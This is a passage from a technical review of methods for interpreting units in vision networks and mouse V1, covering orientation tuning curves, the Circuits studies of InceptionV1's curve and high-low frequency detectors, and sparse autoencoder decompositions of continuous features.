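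|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.918 | 5 | 0 |
| DINOv2 | 0.628 | 1 | 0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.574 | 1 (tied) | 0 |
| DeiT III | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| MAE | 0.362 | 1 | 4 |
| AIMv2 | 0.227 | 1 (tied) | 4 |

The two DINO models, which keep the orientation code longest without carrying it to the end, come first, and AIMv2 comes last. A prediction of this made beforehand would have had a 1 in 60 chance of being right by luck. But the DINO models are closely related and were already known to work well when frozen. The explanation is also flexible. AIMv2 supposedly does badly because its code disappears too early, and MAE because its code persists to the end, yet DeiT III, whose curve rises and falls in the ordinary way, scores about the same as MAE.

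The results on individual tasks don't follow a simple pattern either. MAE was best at estimating which way surfaces face, and AIMv2 tied for best at image retrieval. The retrieval result may not mean much, because all six scores are multiples of 1/32 to within rounding, which suggests a very small test.

The second claim is about where to start training when adapting a network to a new task, since people often freeze the early blocks and train only the rest. Mohan and colleagues tried nine starting points in each of six models, on nine tasks with five repeats. They report that the best starting point was at or very close to the peak of RSS in every model, for example about a quarter of the way through DINOv3. Of nine measures that can be computed before any training, RSS correlated most strongly with performance, at 0.83.

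MAE fits the rule poorly. Its RSS is highest at the last layer, which implies training only the last block, yet the researchers also report that performance falls sharply when training starts in the last few blocks. At least one of these statements needs an exception for MAE. The evidence is also limited because three of the six models are different sizes of DINOv3, and the training set had only 983 images from eight buildings. The researchers rescaled the scores within each model, so the curves don't show whether choosing the best block improves accuracy by ten points or by less than one. RSS looks like a reasonable first guess for where to start training, at least in DINO models, but six models with no significance test can't establish a general link between orientation and performance.

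### A tuning equation from a language model

IRIS fits each selective unit with a von Mises curve, which is smooth at its peak whatever its width. Recordings from mouse V1 suggest that this shape is wrong for many cells. Kenneth Harris's laboratory at University College London found the mismatch by having a language model search for a better equation.

Physiologists usually describe a cell's response to drifting gratings with two Gaussian bumps, one for each direction of motion. The activity of a population of such cells should vary almost entirely along a few dimensions, but the recordings showed variation along many more.

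*How to collaborate with AI*, the laboratory's essay in The Transmitter, describes the search. The language model wrote each candidate equation as a short Python program, and a fixed piece of code scored how well it fitted the recorded tuning curves. The next prompt included the code and scores of earlier attempts, along with plots showing where their curves missed the data. The model read the plots and wrote a revised equation. Harris (2025) adds that the model wrote comments in the code describing how it had used the plots. The search took 45 minutes, tried a few hundred equations and cost $8.25.

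The main change in the winning equation was to replace the Gaussian's power of 2 with a free exponent p. For a single peak, one can write it as

r(Δ) = b + A exp(−(|Δ|/w)^p)

where Δ is the distance from the preferred orientation, w sets the width, and b and A are the floor and height as before. With p = 2 this is a Gaussian. *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*, a conference abstract on the project, reports that the fits to mouse V1 clustered around p = 1, which gives the curve a sharp point. The table compares the two shapes at the example unit's half-width of 20 degrees, with no floor.

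| Distance from preferred angle | Response, p = 2 | Response, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 99% | 93% |
| 5° | 96% | 84% |
| 10° | 84% | 71% |
| 20° | 50% | 50% |
| 45° | 3% | 21% |

Small errors in a stated angle reduce the response more when a cell's tuning curve is pointed. An error of 5 degrees reduces it by 16%, compared with 4% for the smooth curve. The nearest of the four everyday orientation terms would yield on average 69% of the peak response, compared with 77% for the smooth curve. The half-width alone doesn't distinguish the two curves, so a full description of a pointed cell should include p.

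The Transmitter reports that the fits to single cells improve only modestly, and only near the peak. The effect on the population is much larger. Principal component analysis splits the activity of many cells into independent patterns, ordered by how much variance each explains. If all cells have the same tuning curve and their preferred angles are evenly spread, these patterns are sine and cosine waves over orientation, and the variance of each is proportional to the squared strength of that wave in the tuning curve. A sharp point requires fast waves, which a smooth bump almost entirely lacks.

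For p below 2, the strength of a wave eventually falls as its frequency to the power −(p + 1), so the variance of the nth component falls as n to the power −2(p + 1), the exponent Harris gives. With p = 1, variance falls as n⁻⁴, which matches the recordings. It drops by a factor of 16 between the 10th and 20th components, compared with about 300 billion for a Gaussian with a half-width of 20 degrees. For p between 1 and 2, the peak has no visible corner, but its curvature is infinite at the top, which is enough to make the variance decline more slowly than it does for a Gaussian.

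The strongest evidence for the equation is that the search never used the population data. The preprint *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery* reports that the system's only objective was to fit single cells. The researchers knew that smooth tuning curves couldn't produce the observed population pattern, but they hadn't given the language model this information. The equation also fitted head-direction cells, which signal which way an animal is facing, better than the classical models did. In simulations, a linear readout could separate very similar angles using cells with pointed tuning curves, but not using cells with smooth ones, even with arbitrarily large weights.

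The exact exponent is less certain, because noise makes the small components hard to estimate. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* develops methods for recordings with more neurons than trials and disputes an earlier claim that activity in mouse V1 follows a power law. Applying those methods to the grating data would help check the n⁻⁴ result. Fitting p to the units of a vision transformer would also be easy, since the IRIS gratings are 5 degrees apart and the two shapes differ by 12 percentage points at that distance.

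The language model could succeed here because a program checked every proposal against data. Researchers chose the question, the recordings and the score, and they worked out why the equation mattered. Similar checks could improve captions if a program drew a grating from each proposed description and returned the unit's response to the model.

### What the chosen patterns miss

Controlled patterns can reveal only the properties that the experimenter varies, and an early study of an image classifier shows how misleading this can be. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) tested the 22,096 distinct units of AlexNet with 362 stimuli from earlier experiments on V4 cells, made from 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations each. They fitted each unit's responses with a model of V4 tuning, which describes the curvature a unit prefers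 on a shape's outline and the position of that curvature around the shape's centre.

The fitted models described many units about as well as they describe good V4 cells. Training was necessary for this, since only about 14% of units in an untrained copy had a correlation above 0.5 with their fitted model. One unit in the second layer had a correlation of 0.78, and its fit indicated that it responded most strongly to a sharp corner pointing to the upper left.

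Pospisil and colleagues then found that, of 50,000 photographs, those that excited the unit most contained lines at one orientation, with or without a corner. The shapes with a corner at the upper left had excited the unit because they also had long edges running towards that corner. The unit was an orientation detector, and the curvature model had fitted it well only because the shapes didn't vary orientation and curvature separately. In this case, the researchers used top-activating images to correct an error made with controlled patterns. IRIS could lead to the reverse mistake of labelling a unit as an orientation detector when it needs a corner or a texture, since such a unit may still respond to some gratings more than others.

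Gratings also look very little like photographs, as Mohan and colleagues acknowledge. A photograph can place several edges in a receptive field at once, and a tuning curve measured with one grating at a time doesn't show how the unit combines them. Pospisil and colleagues compared a unit's response to the best photograph with its response to the best shape, a simple check that would also work for gratings. For the ten most V4-like units in each layer, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in layers two to four, and more than eight times in the last layer. A large ratio means the tuning curve covers only a small part of what drives the unit.

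The last layer is especially informative because each unit has a known function, which is to represent an object class such as red wolf. The red wolf unit nevertheless responded systematically to the plain shapes, and its preferences fitted the curvature model with a correlation of 0.73, perhaps because of the animal's pointed ears. Someone with only the shape data could easily have mistaken it for a curvature detector. Similarly, a stripe-selective unit in a middle layer might mainly help the network recognise fences or fur.

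The selectivity of single units is also a weak indicator of how much orientation information a layer holds. Lima and colleagues showed gratings to eight types of mouse digital twin and trained a linear readout to sort them into eight orientations. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 78% (chance is 12.5%), but it correlated only weakly with the units' average selectivity (r = 0.31, p = 0.053). Average selectivity correlated more strongly with how well a readout could detect the direction of moving dots (r = 0.64). These correlations are rough because they come from only eight types of network. The weak correlation with orientation accuracy is unsurprising, though, because a readout can combine many broadly tuned units to determine an angle that no single unit specifies.

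To find out whether a network uses a unit's orientation preference, a researcher has to change the unit's activity and measure the effect on the output. The simplest way is to delete the unit, as Hernandez and colleagues did with units whose captions contained many adjectives. For an orientation unit, the informative comparison would be between images that differ only in the angle of their edges. If deleting the unit harms performance equally at every angle, its tuning curve may be accurate and still not explain the unit's role in the network.

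## Families of early features identified by experts

Controlled patterns and top-activating photographs can both mislead, but usually in different ways, so in 2020 and 2021 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI tested the same units with several kinds of evidence. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 units, and named the project Circuits, after their term for a group of units and the weights that connect them.

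Experts organised the units into families. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Gabor filters are a family because one equation describes them all, with different parameters for each. A family name and a few numbers can describe a unit more exactly than a caption does. The example unit from the earlier sections would be "Gabor filter, stripes at 30 degrees, 16 cycles per image".

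### Sorting the first five layers

The first five layers have 1,056 units. Olah's team sorted them by looking at optimized images, photographs that activate each unit, and the unit's connections to neighbouring layers. The project grew out of Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time on every unit in the network. The team studied some units for months and many others for a few minutes.

| Layer | Units | Some of the families | Sizes of particular families |
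|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast | 85% in these two together |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Gabor, complex Gabor, low frequency, colour contrast, hatching | – |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures | lines: about 25% |
| mixed3a | 256 | curves, triangles, small circles, high-low frequency | high-low frequency: 15 units |
| mixed3b | 480 | boundaries, curves, spirals, fur, early heads | curves: 10 units |

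Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary, reports that 85% of first-layer units belong to the two main families, which leaves nine or ten outside them. Complex Gabor units in the second layer tolerate changes in phase, like the complex cells of V1, because each receives positive weights from several Gabor filters at similar angles, including pairs with light and dark reversed.

Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, estimated that the team had good explanations for about 80% of the units in early vision, which would leave roughly 210 of the 1,056 without one. Across the whole network, the team understood about 3,000 units "quite well". The deepest of the five early layers was especially difficult because many of its units are too complicated for a low-level label but not yet specific to any object. Units with a family label aren't necessarily understood either.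 The team believed that some families were real, but considered many to be categories of convenience or had low confidence in them.

### Testing the curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are the most thoroughly studied family. Each detector responds to arcs of a particular orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. An arc has an inside and an outside, so its orientation repeats every 360 degrees instead of every 180. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) set out to show that curves cause the responses, that the units respond to many kinds of curve, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover all orientations.

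They began with optimized images, which a program makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise a unit's activation. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it increased the response. The result was always a curve, even when the program also rewarded differences between the images, which is strong evidence against a second pattern that the units respond to equally well. The optimized images also help with a familiar captioning problem. Many of the photographs that most activate unit 379, one of the ten, show clocks, but its optimized image is a curve.

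The optimized images contain small lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call "combing". One possible explanation they give is that many curves in photographs, such as clock rims and spoked wheels, have lines like these. They do not clearly favour any one explanation.

An optimized image shows only what produces the strongest response, so Cammarata and colleagues also sampled photographs from the whole activation range of unit 379. The unit's response falls gradually as the match gets worse. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the preferred orientation, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Most images with activations near zero had straight lines or no arcs. The images that suppressed the unit most had curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

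Nick Cammarata then labelled over 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated images. Activation separated the labels well, but the unit is active in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly. To compare the importance of strong and weak responses, the researchers multiplied each activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 10 that occurs once in 1,000 cases counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs once in 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

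The positive activations of unit 379 follow an exponential distribution, so the top 1% of them contribute only about 6% of the unit's total output. A study limited to the top images would miss nearly everything the unit passes to the next layer.

The other 45% of the output is the weakest point in the case for unit 379. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and noisy images. They made pictures of the previous layer's contribution to each response, and many of these contained faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked. But the previous layer has its own curve detectors, which connect strongly to unit 379, so the pictures would show curves whenever those detectors were active, even if they had responded to something else. Labels from a second person would have been better evidence.

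The curves in photographs don't come with a known angle or radius, so the researchers drew artificial curves and varied both. The best drawings activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, which rules out that the units depend on some texture or lighting that accompanies curves in photographs.

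Tighter curves activated a unit over a wider range of orientations. This makes sense geometrically, since a 60-pixel arc turns through 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, but only 14 degrees if its radius is 240 pixels. Barely visible changes in the angle or radius of a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the tuning is less smooth than a fitted curve would suggest.

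The researchers also drew sharp angles, to check that the units didn't respond to any shape with a line in the right direction. Pospisil and colleagues had found that problem in AlexNet, where a line detector looked like a corner detector. Unit 379 responded when either arm of the angle lined up with part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the two arms together approximated the curve. Rounding the corner raised the response further. The unit therefore responds to curvature, although a straight edge at the right orientation still partly activates it.

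To test whether the ten units form a family, the researchers rotated photographs that activated them and recorded how the responses changed. As one unit's response faded, another's grew, as expected if the units are rotated copies of one detector. The researchers then summarised the responses to drawn curves in a radial tuning curve, where the direction from the centre is the orientation of the drawn curve and the distance is the response.

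Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, but the plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. In the two layers before it, curve detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, but these "echoes" are absent in mixed3b.

Radial tuning curves can also mislead. In the following layer, unit 406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responds at two other angles. Photographs show that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which explains the extra responses.

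### Reading and rebuilding the curve circuit

All these tests leave out the weights, which show how a unit computes its response. In a convolutional network, the connection between two units is a small grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position. The grid from an early curve detector to a full one is 5 by 5. When both detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights trace an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc. The whole pattern rotates with the full detector's orientation.

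A unit that responded to the drawn curves by coincidence would be unlikely to have weights like these. Olah and colleagues also saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of activation. However, they did not work out what many of the smaller weights do, and their method of combining two successive steps into one grid ignores a nonlinearity between the steps.

In the most demanding test, Olah wrote a short program to set the weights of an artificial network by hand. The network has hundreds of units across five layers, which build from Gabor filters to lines and early curves, then to full curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) found that these artificial detectors approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The description of the algorithm is therefore complete enough to produce working curve detectors, unlike a caption or tuning curve.

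According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the replacement has around 50,000 parameters, which one researcher set without consulting the original network. The task was manageable because most of the units are rotated copies of each other, which reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. But unlike the original, the replacement did not handle changes in colour and texture well. It reproduces the geometry of curve detection, but the weights it leaves out must be part of what makes the original work in varied photographs.

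### High-low frequency detectors

The 15 high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a each respond to a fine pattern on one side of their receptive field and a coarse pattern on the other. Schubert, Voss and colleagues found them while systematically going through the early layers, and tested them in much the same way as the curve detectors (*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, 2021). They were a surprise, whereas anyone familiar with V1 might have guessed that a network would contain curve detectors.

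The optimized images always contained a contrast between fine and coarse patterns, even when the program rewarded variety. The photographs that activated the units most often showed a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird. But they also included the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. The frequency changes at the watermark without any boundary between objects, which rules out the simpler explanation that the units detect object boundaries.

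Schubert and colleagues then drew patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other, and varied both the angle of the dividing line and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and the family covered all 360 degrees. Swapping the high- and low-frequency sides is equivalent to rotating the pattern by 180 degrees, so a pattern that strongly activates one unit should not activate it after the swap.

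The weights suggest that the network builds each high-low detector from detectors of fine and coarse texture in the previous layer, and creates the angle by arranging them in space. For every high-low unit, the strongest inputs fell into the same two groups, one that responded to fine textures and one that responded to coarse textures. The other plausible explanation was that the previous layer already contained cruder high-low detectors at various angles.

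To isolate the groups, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. If w(p, c) is the weight from earlier unit c at position p, the result has the form

w(p, c) ≈ S_H(p) h_c + S_L(p) l_c

The numbers h_c and l_c, which cannot be negative, state how much unit c belongs to the fine and the coarse group. The maps S_H and S_L give the effect of each group at each position and can have either sign. In the detectors, the two maps are nearly opposites, so S_L ≈ −S_H. The total input to a detector is then approximately

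input ≈ Σ S_H(p) [H(p) − L(p)]

where the sum runs over positions, and H(p) and L(p) are the combined activity of the fine and coarse groups at position p. As a simplified example, let S_H be +1 on the left and −1 on the right. Fine texture on the left (H = 1, L = 0) and coarse texture on the right (H = 0, L = 1) give 1 + 1 = 2. Swapping the sides gives −2, which the network sets to zero. Fine texture everywhere gives 1 − 1 = 0. The detector therefore measures a difference in fineness across its receptive field and ignores texture that is the same on both sides.

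The equation depends on the two groups representing fineness. Schubert and colleagues tested this with single-frequency patterns at various angles. The groups' responses depended on the frequency and varied little with the angle.

InceptionV1 connects these layers through a small number of channels, which might have made the factorization unusually clean. The researchers found similar groups in other networks without this bottleneck, so the architecture alone doesn't explain them. One of the earlier units detects contrasting textures and so has a spatial structure of its own, but its weights to a high-low unit suggest that it contributes mainly by detecting fine texture.

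In the next layer, mixed3b, high-low detectors mostly help to detect boundaries. Of the 20 units there with the strongest connections to the family, eight take part in boundary detection. Unit 345, which detects vertical boundaries, receives strong positive weights from high-low units that respond to a change across a vertical line, whichever side has the finer detail. It combines these inputs with evidence from edges and colour contrast. Negative weights are also useful, because a high-low response can be evidence against an object that should be continuous at that point.

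Detecting a change in fineness is useful in photographs because cameras blur whatever is out of focus, and people also use blur to judge depth (Entezari and Bair, 2019). Schubert and colleagues found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. Some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that brains might contain such detectors too. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) describes cells in mouse V1 that respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency.

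### Would a caption have revealed the pattern?

Schubert and colleagues did not caption the photographs, so the following is analysis, not a measured result. A describer who saw the top crops together could plausibly write "sharp, textured objects against blurred backgrounds", which would be a fairly good description. Cropping wouldn't make it much less accurate, because enlarging a crop changes both frequencies but not their ratio. A pipeline that captions each image separately would probably do worse, because captions like "a microphone" and "a hummingbird" don't indicate the pattern the images share.

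Even the good caption would omit which side is fine and at what angle the frequencies meet, so it would fit all 15 units equally well. The usual scores might not reveal this. An image generator given the caption would draw something like a sharp bird against a blurred garden. The bird's outline runs in every direction, so it would probably include each unit's preferred transition, and the caption would score well for all of them. The caption would also wrongly suggest that the units need an object and a background, which the watermark shows they don't.

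A describer could correct these errors by looking at drawn patterns as well as photographs, or at photographs that differ only in which side is blurred. But someone has to suspect a pattern before drawing it, whereas optimized images showed the contrast between fine and coarse detail without anyone having to think of it first.

Automated labels from a fixed list of concepts describe early features less well. Network Dissection (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compares units with labelled concepts in a large image collection. When Olah's team compared its own categories with Network Dissection's labels for mixed3b, many apparent curve and boundary detectors weakly matched other concepts, often objects that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. The best match for unit 372 was a cat, but the team concluded that the unit detects whiskers pointing left.

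### How much does expert validation establish?

The evidence for the curve detectors is strong because the tests have different weaknesses. Someone who looked only at photographs could be misled by clocks, which the drawn curves don't contain. A detector of cup rims could look like a curve detector when tested on drawn curves, but photographs would show the difference. The tests based on weights are less independent because they rely on the team's labels for earlier units, so a mistake in one layer can carry over into the explanation of the next. The hand-built network partly avoids this problem because it has to work starting from raw pixels.

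The evidence is not this strong for the taxonomy as a whole. Citing the families as "expert-validated" obscures the difference between the ten curve detectors, which survived months of testing, and a texture unit that someone labelled after a few minutes. Olah and colleagues argue that optimized images and photographs together are quite strong evidence, and for a clear Gabor filter they probably are. But when a unit fits several categories, a label based on a quick look depends much more on the judgement of the person sorting.

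Early units can also be sorted by which changes they tolerate, whereas the Circuits families mostly sort them by the pattern they detect. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) places units of the VGG-19 network on a spectrum between texture detectors and shape detectors. One texture detector responds to a dark grid of the right scale at any position and angle. One shape detector responds to a circular pattern in a particular place, in many sizes and colours. The evidence for curve detectors doesn't show which scheme is better for the other thousand units.

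Some outside evidence supports the families in the first two layers. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) used independent component analysis, which splits a layer's activity into statistically independent parts. With 16 components per layer, the researchers recovered every property they expected from the Circuits families, including the frequency, angle and phase of Gabor filters. But they had drawn up the list of properties from those families beforehand, and they judged by eye which components matched it. The result confirms that these properties matter in the two layers, but it is weaker evidence for where the boundaries between families should be.

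The clearest gap is the lack of data on agreement between raters. Cammarata labelled the curve photographs alone, so it is unknown how often a second person would have chosen the same labels. Olah's team also published its families without an agreement rate. Hernandez and colleagues collected three descriptions of each unit from crowd workers, and these agreed only loosely, though choosing from a list of families should be easier than writing free text.

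A useful measure of agreement between raters would have to allow for chance. If the two main families in the first layer are about equal in size, two raters who assigned labels at random, in proportion to the size of each family, would agree on 38% of the units. Testing the later layers would be more informative, since they have over a dozen families and the boundaries between them are less obvious.

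The raters should include vision scientists, because the experts who sorted InceptionV1's units were machine-learning researchers. Neuroscientists did advise them, and Olah and colleagues credit Brian Wandell with challenging them in 2019 for not using tuning curves and with stressing the importance of families. This advice improved the tests, but vision scientists did not label the units independently.

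The team also tested some of its explanations by changing the network. When the researchers removed a detector of right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. However, that detector belongs to a later stage of processing than the families described here.

### Units that respond to more than one thing

Sorting units into families works only if each unit has one main function, and many don't. Olah and colleagues call these units polysemantic and describe one in a later layer that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimized to activate the unit show separate patterns for each, so the unit isn't responding to something that cats and cars share. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which makes it very difficult to read an algorithm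 from the weights.

Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars in one layer, but in the next layer the car information was spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition and propose that it benefits the network, which needs fewer units and can still tell cars from dogs in later layers as long as the two rarely appear together. A researcher who examines units one at a time could never find a feature stored this way.

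The same problem affects the curve family. Besides the ten curve detectors, mixed3b has "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations. Cammarata and colleagues count these units separately and suggest that they help fill the gaps in the radial tuning curve. This sorting affects the claim that curve detectors have no second function. If units with two preferred orientations go in a separate family, the remaining curve detectors will seem to have only one function partly because of how the researchers chose them.

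A tuning curve for a double curve unit would show peaks at two orientations, but it can't show whether the network uses them as one feature or two. A later layer could use the unit for either orientation by combining it with other units that respond to only one of them. Each feature would then be a direction across several units in the activation space of the unit's layer. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* supports this reading, since a sparse autoencoder split one double curve unit mainly into two single-curve features and a weaker double-curve feature.

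## Decompositions learned from network activations

If a feature is a direction across several units, a researcher has to find that direction before measuring its tuning curve. Searching by hand is impractical because even a 480-unit layer has infinitely many directions. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of candidate directions from the activations, without labels. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are a good test of this method because experts have already described them in detail.

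### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

At each position in an image, a layer of InceptionV1 produces an activation vector x, with one number per unit. The autoencoder's encoder turns x into a longer list of feature activations:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

where wᵢ and cᵢ are learned weights and a learned bias. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the dictionary, in which feature i has the direction dᵢ:

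x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The dictionary has more directions than the layer has units, so many different combinations could rebuild x equally well. Training chooses between them by minimising

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on activity, which favours explanations with few active features. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest activations (TopK).

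As an invented example, suppose a layer has a double-curve unit, a left-curve unit and a right-curve unit. A left curve produces the activations (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a right curve produces (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the dictionary contained one direction per unit, each curve would need two features, with a total activity of 1.4. If it instead contained the two activation vectors, each curve would need one feature, with an activity of 1. The penalty therefore favours one feature per curve, even though no single unit separates the curves in that way.

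Olshausen and Field's 1996 algorithm, an early form of this method, learned oriented filters from small patches of photographs rather than from network activations.

### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

Liv Gorton first applied sparse autoencoders to the five early layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. The dictionaries had twice as many features as units in the first layer and eight times as many in the last two. Gorton judged each feature by looking at an image optimized to activate it and at photographs that activated it at ten different levels. For the curve features, Gorton also repeated Cammarata and colleagues' tests with drawn curves.

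Some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations that no single unit covered, filling several gaps in the family's radial tuning curve.

The autoencoder split the double-curve unit into two single-curve features, but a double-curve feature also remained. Gorton suspected this was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with stronger penalties. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This is the change we would expect from the invented example if the two curves rarely occur together, because a separate feature for each curve then needs the least total activity. However, the experiment covers only one unit, and the double-curve feature did not disappear.

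The method also separated some units that Olah's team had found hard to label. One second-layer unit they could not categorise split into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A unit for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature, both at the same orientation.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents these results as examples. Gorton does not count how many features are interpretable, how many units split cleanly or how many orientations the features cover. Gorton expects the examples to be representative but does not defend this systematically.

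The warning about features spread across branches probably matters less for curves than for other features. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all branches of mixed3b, the most concentrated features had about 80% of their positive weight in the branch used for the original curve results, and a disproportionate number of them were curve detectors. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examined the network's middle layers, but found mainly animal parts, poses and colours.

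### A circle cut into wedges

Curve orientation is continuous, so another detector could always fit between two neighbouring ones. Fel and colleagues therefore argue that the autoencoder creates the separate curve features and that the network itself has one continuous feature.

Suppose a layer represents the direction θ that a curve faces as a point on a circle:

(cos θ, sin θ)

These two coordinates represent every angle exactly. Stripes look the same after a half-turn, so their coordinates are (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), which puts stripes at 30 degrees at (0.5, 0.87). If the autoencoder can use only one direction at a time, a point at an angle δ from the nearest direction loses a fraction sin²δ of its squared length. The table gives the loss for evenly spaced directions.

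| Directions | Angle between neighbours | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% | 50% |
| 10 | 36° | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 15° | 0.6% | 1.7% |

It takes 19 directions to bring the average loss below 1%, and each of them responds only to its own wedge of angles.

Most autoencoders allow more than one direction to be active at a time. If two can be active together, four directions, pointing both ways along the two axes, can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. But their total activity averages 4/π, or about 1.27, times the length of the vector, whereas a single direction at the right angle needs activity equal to only the length itself. The sparsity penalty therefore favors directions that each cover a narrow wedge of the circle, even where accurate reconstruction doesn't require them.

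In a toy experiment in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. The larger dictionaries divided the circle into narrower arcs, which reduced the loss slightly. The loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of features.

When the points also varied in strength, with distances from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving at about two features per dimension, or four for a circle. The encoder's fixed threshold is a likely reason, because the range of directions that activates a feature then depends on the input's strength. A feature that becomes active when wᵢ·x exceeds 0.9 responds within 26 degrees of its direction if the input has strength 1. At strength 2 it responds within 63 degrees, and at strength 0.5 it never responds.

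This matters for low-level features because the contrast of edges varies widely in photographs. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength the more realistic case, and think it is probably the best argument that tiling isn't a serious problem in practice. However, they tested only autoencoders with thresholds. A TopK rule could behave differently, because contrast affects which activations are largest much less than it affects whether they pass a threshold.

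Their evidence from a real vision network doesn't settle the question. In a dictionary of 7,680 features for mixed3b, a meaningful share had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Narrow wedges would produce such neighbours, but so would duplicates, which the penalty does little to discourage.

Where tiling does happen, it can crowd out other features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary that kept benefiting from extra directions for one common continuous feature, while every other feature needed only one. With 100 million directions available, the dictionary covered only 3 million features. A dictionary for a layer with many edge features could in principle miss rarer textures in the same way.

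### Putting the pieces back together

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an autoencoder can represent a curved structure such as a circle. In capture, the same few directions are active at every point, and their changing activations trace the shape. In tiling, different directions cover different regions. An autoencoder that tiles a circle still contains the information about it. Trained autoencoders mostly mixed the two, with many redundant features, some narrowly tuned and some broadly. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution.

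Their account explains why two training runs can produce different features from the same network. Ten wedges can start at any angle and still cover the circle equally well. It also shows a problem with captioning features one at a time. "Curves facing the upper left" may be an accurate caption for one feature, but a set of such captions doesn't show that the features are pieces of one property.

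To recover the whole shape, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only which features were on or off for each input, then fitted a model of how strongly each pair tends to occur together or exclude each other. Features for different wedges of one circle mostly exclude each other, so exclusion is as informative as co-occurrence. On synthetic data, the resulting groups matched the true shapes, and combining the features in a group restored the geometry. Their other evidence comes from a language model. InceptionV1's curve features would be a good next test, because the correct grouping is already known.

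The interpretability company Goodfire describes the same idea more plainly, saying that no single feature covers a whole curved structure but a group of features can reconstruct it. The studies by Michaud, Bhalla and Fel are also from Goodfire researchers, so the case against single directions and the main proposed remedy come largely from one organisation.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), also by Gorton, instead builds a set of 32 rotations and reflections into the dictionary for mixed3b from the start. The encoder receives the activation for the original image, and the decoder predicts the activations for all 32 transformed versions, so every feature has 32 directions, one for each version. Two curve features that are rotated copies of each other should have the same directions in a different order, which makes the family easy to recognise. However, the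 researcher has to know the relevant symmetry beforehand, and the rotations come in fixed steps of 22.5 degrees.

### Groups of directions as the basic element

The block-sparse featurizer, which Fel and colleagues introduced in June 2026, learns which directions belong together. It replaces each direction in the dictionary with a block of b directions:

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Here D_g contains the directions of block g, and z_g is a list of b coordinates, which may be negative. The sparsity rule applies to whole blocks. It compares their lengths,

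|z_g| = √(z_g1² + z_g2² + … + z_gb²)

and keeps only the k blocks with the greatest length. Turning the axes inside a block changes the coordinates but not the length, so the rule doesn't favour any particular angle.

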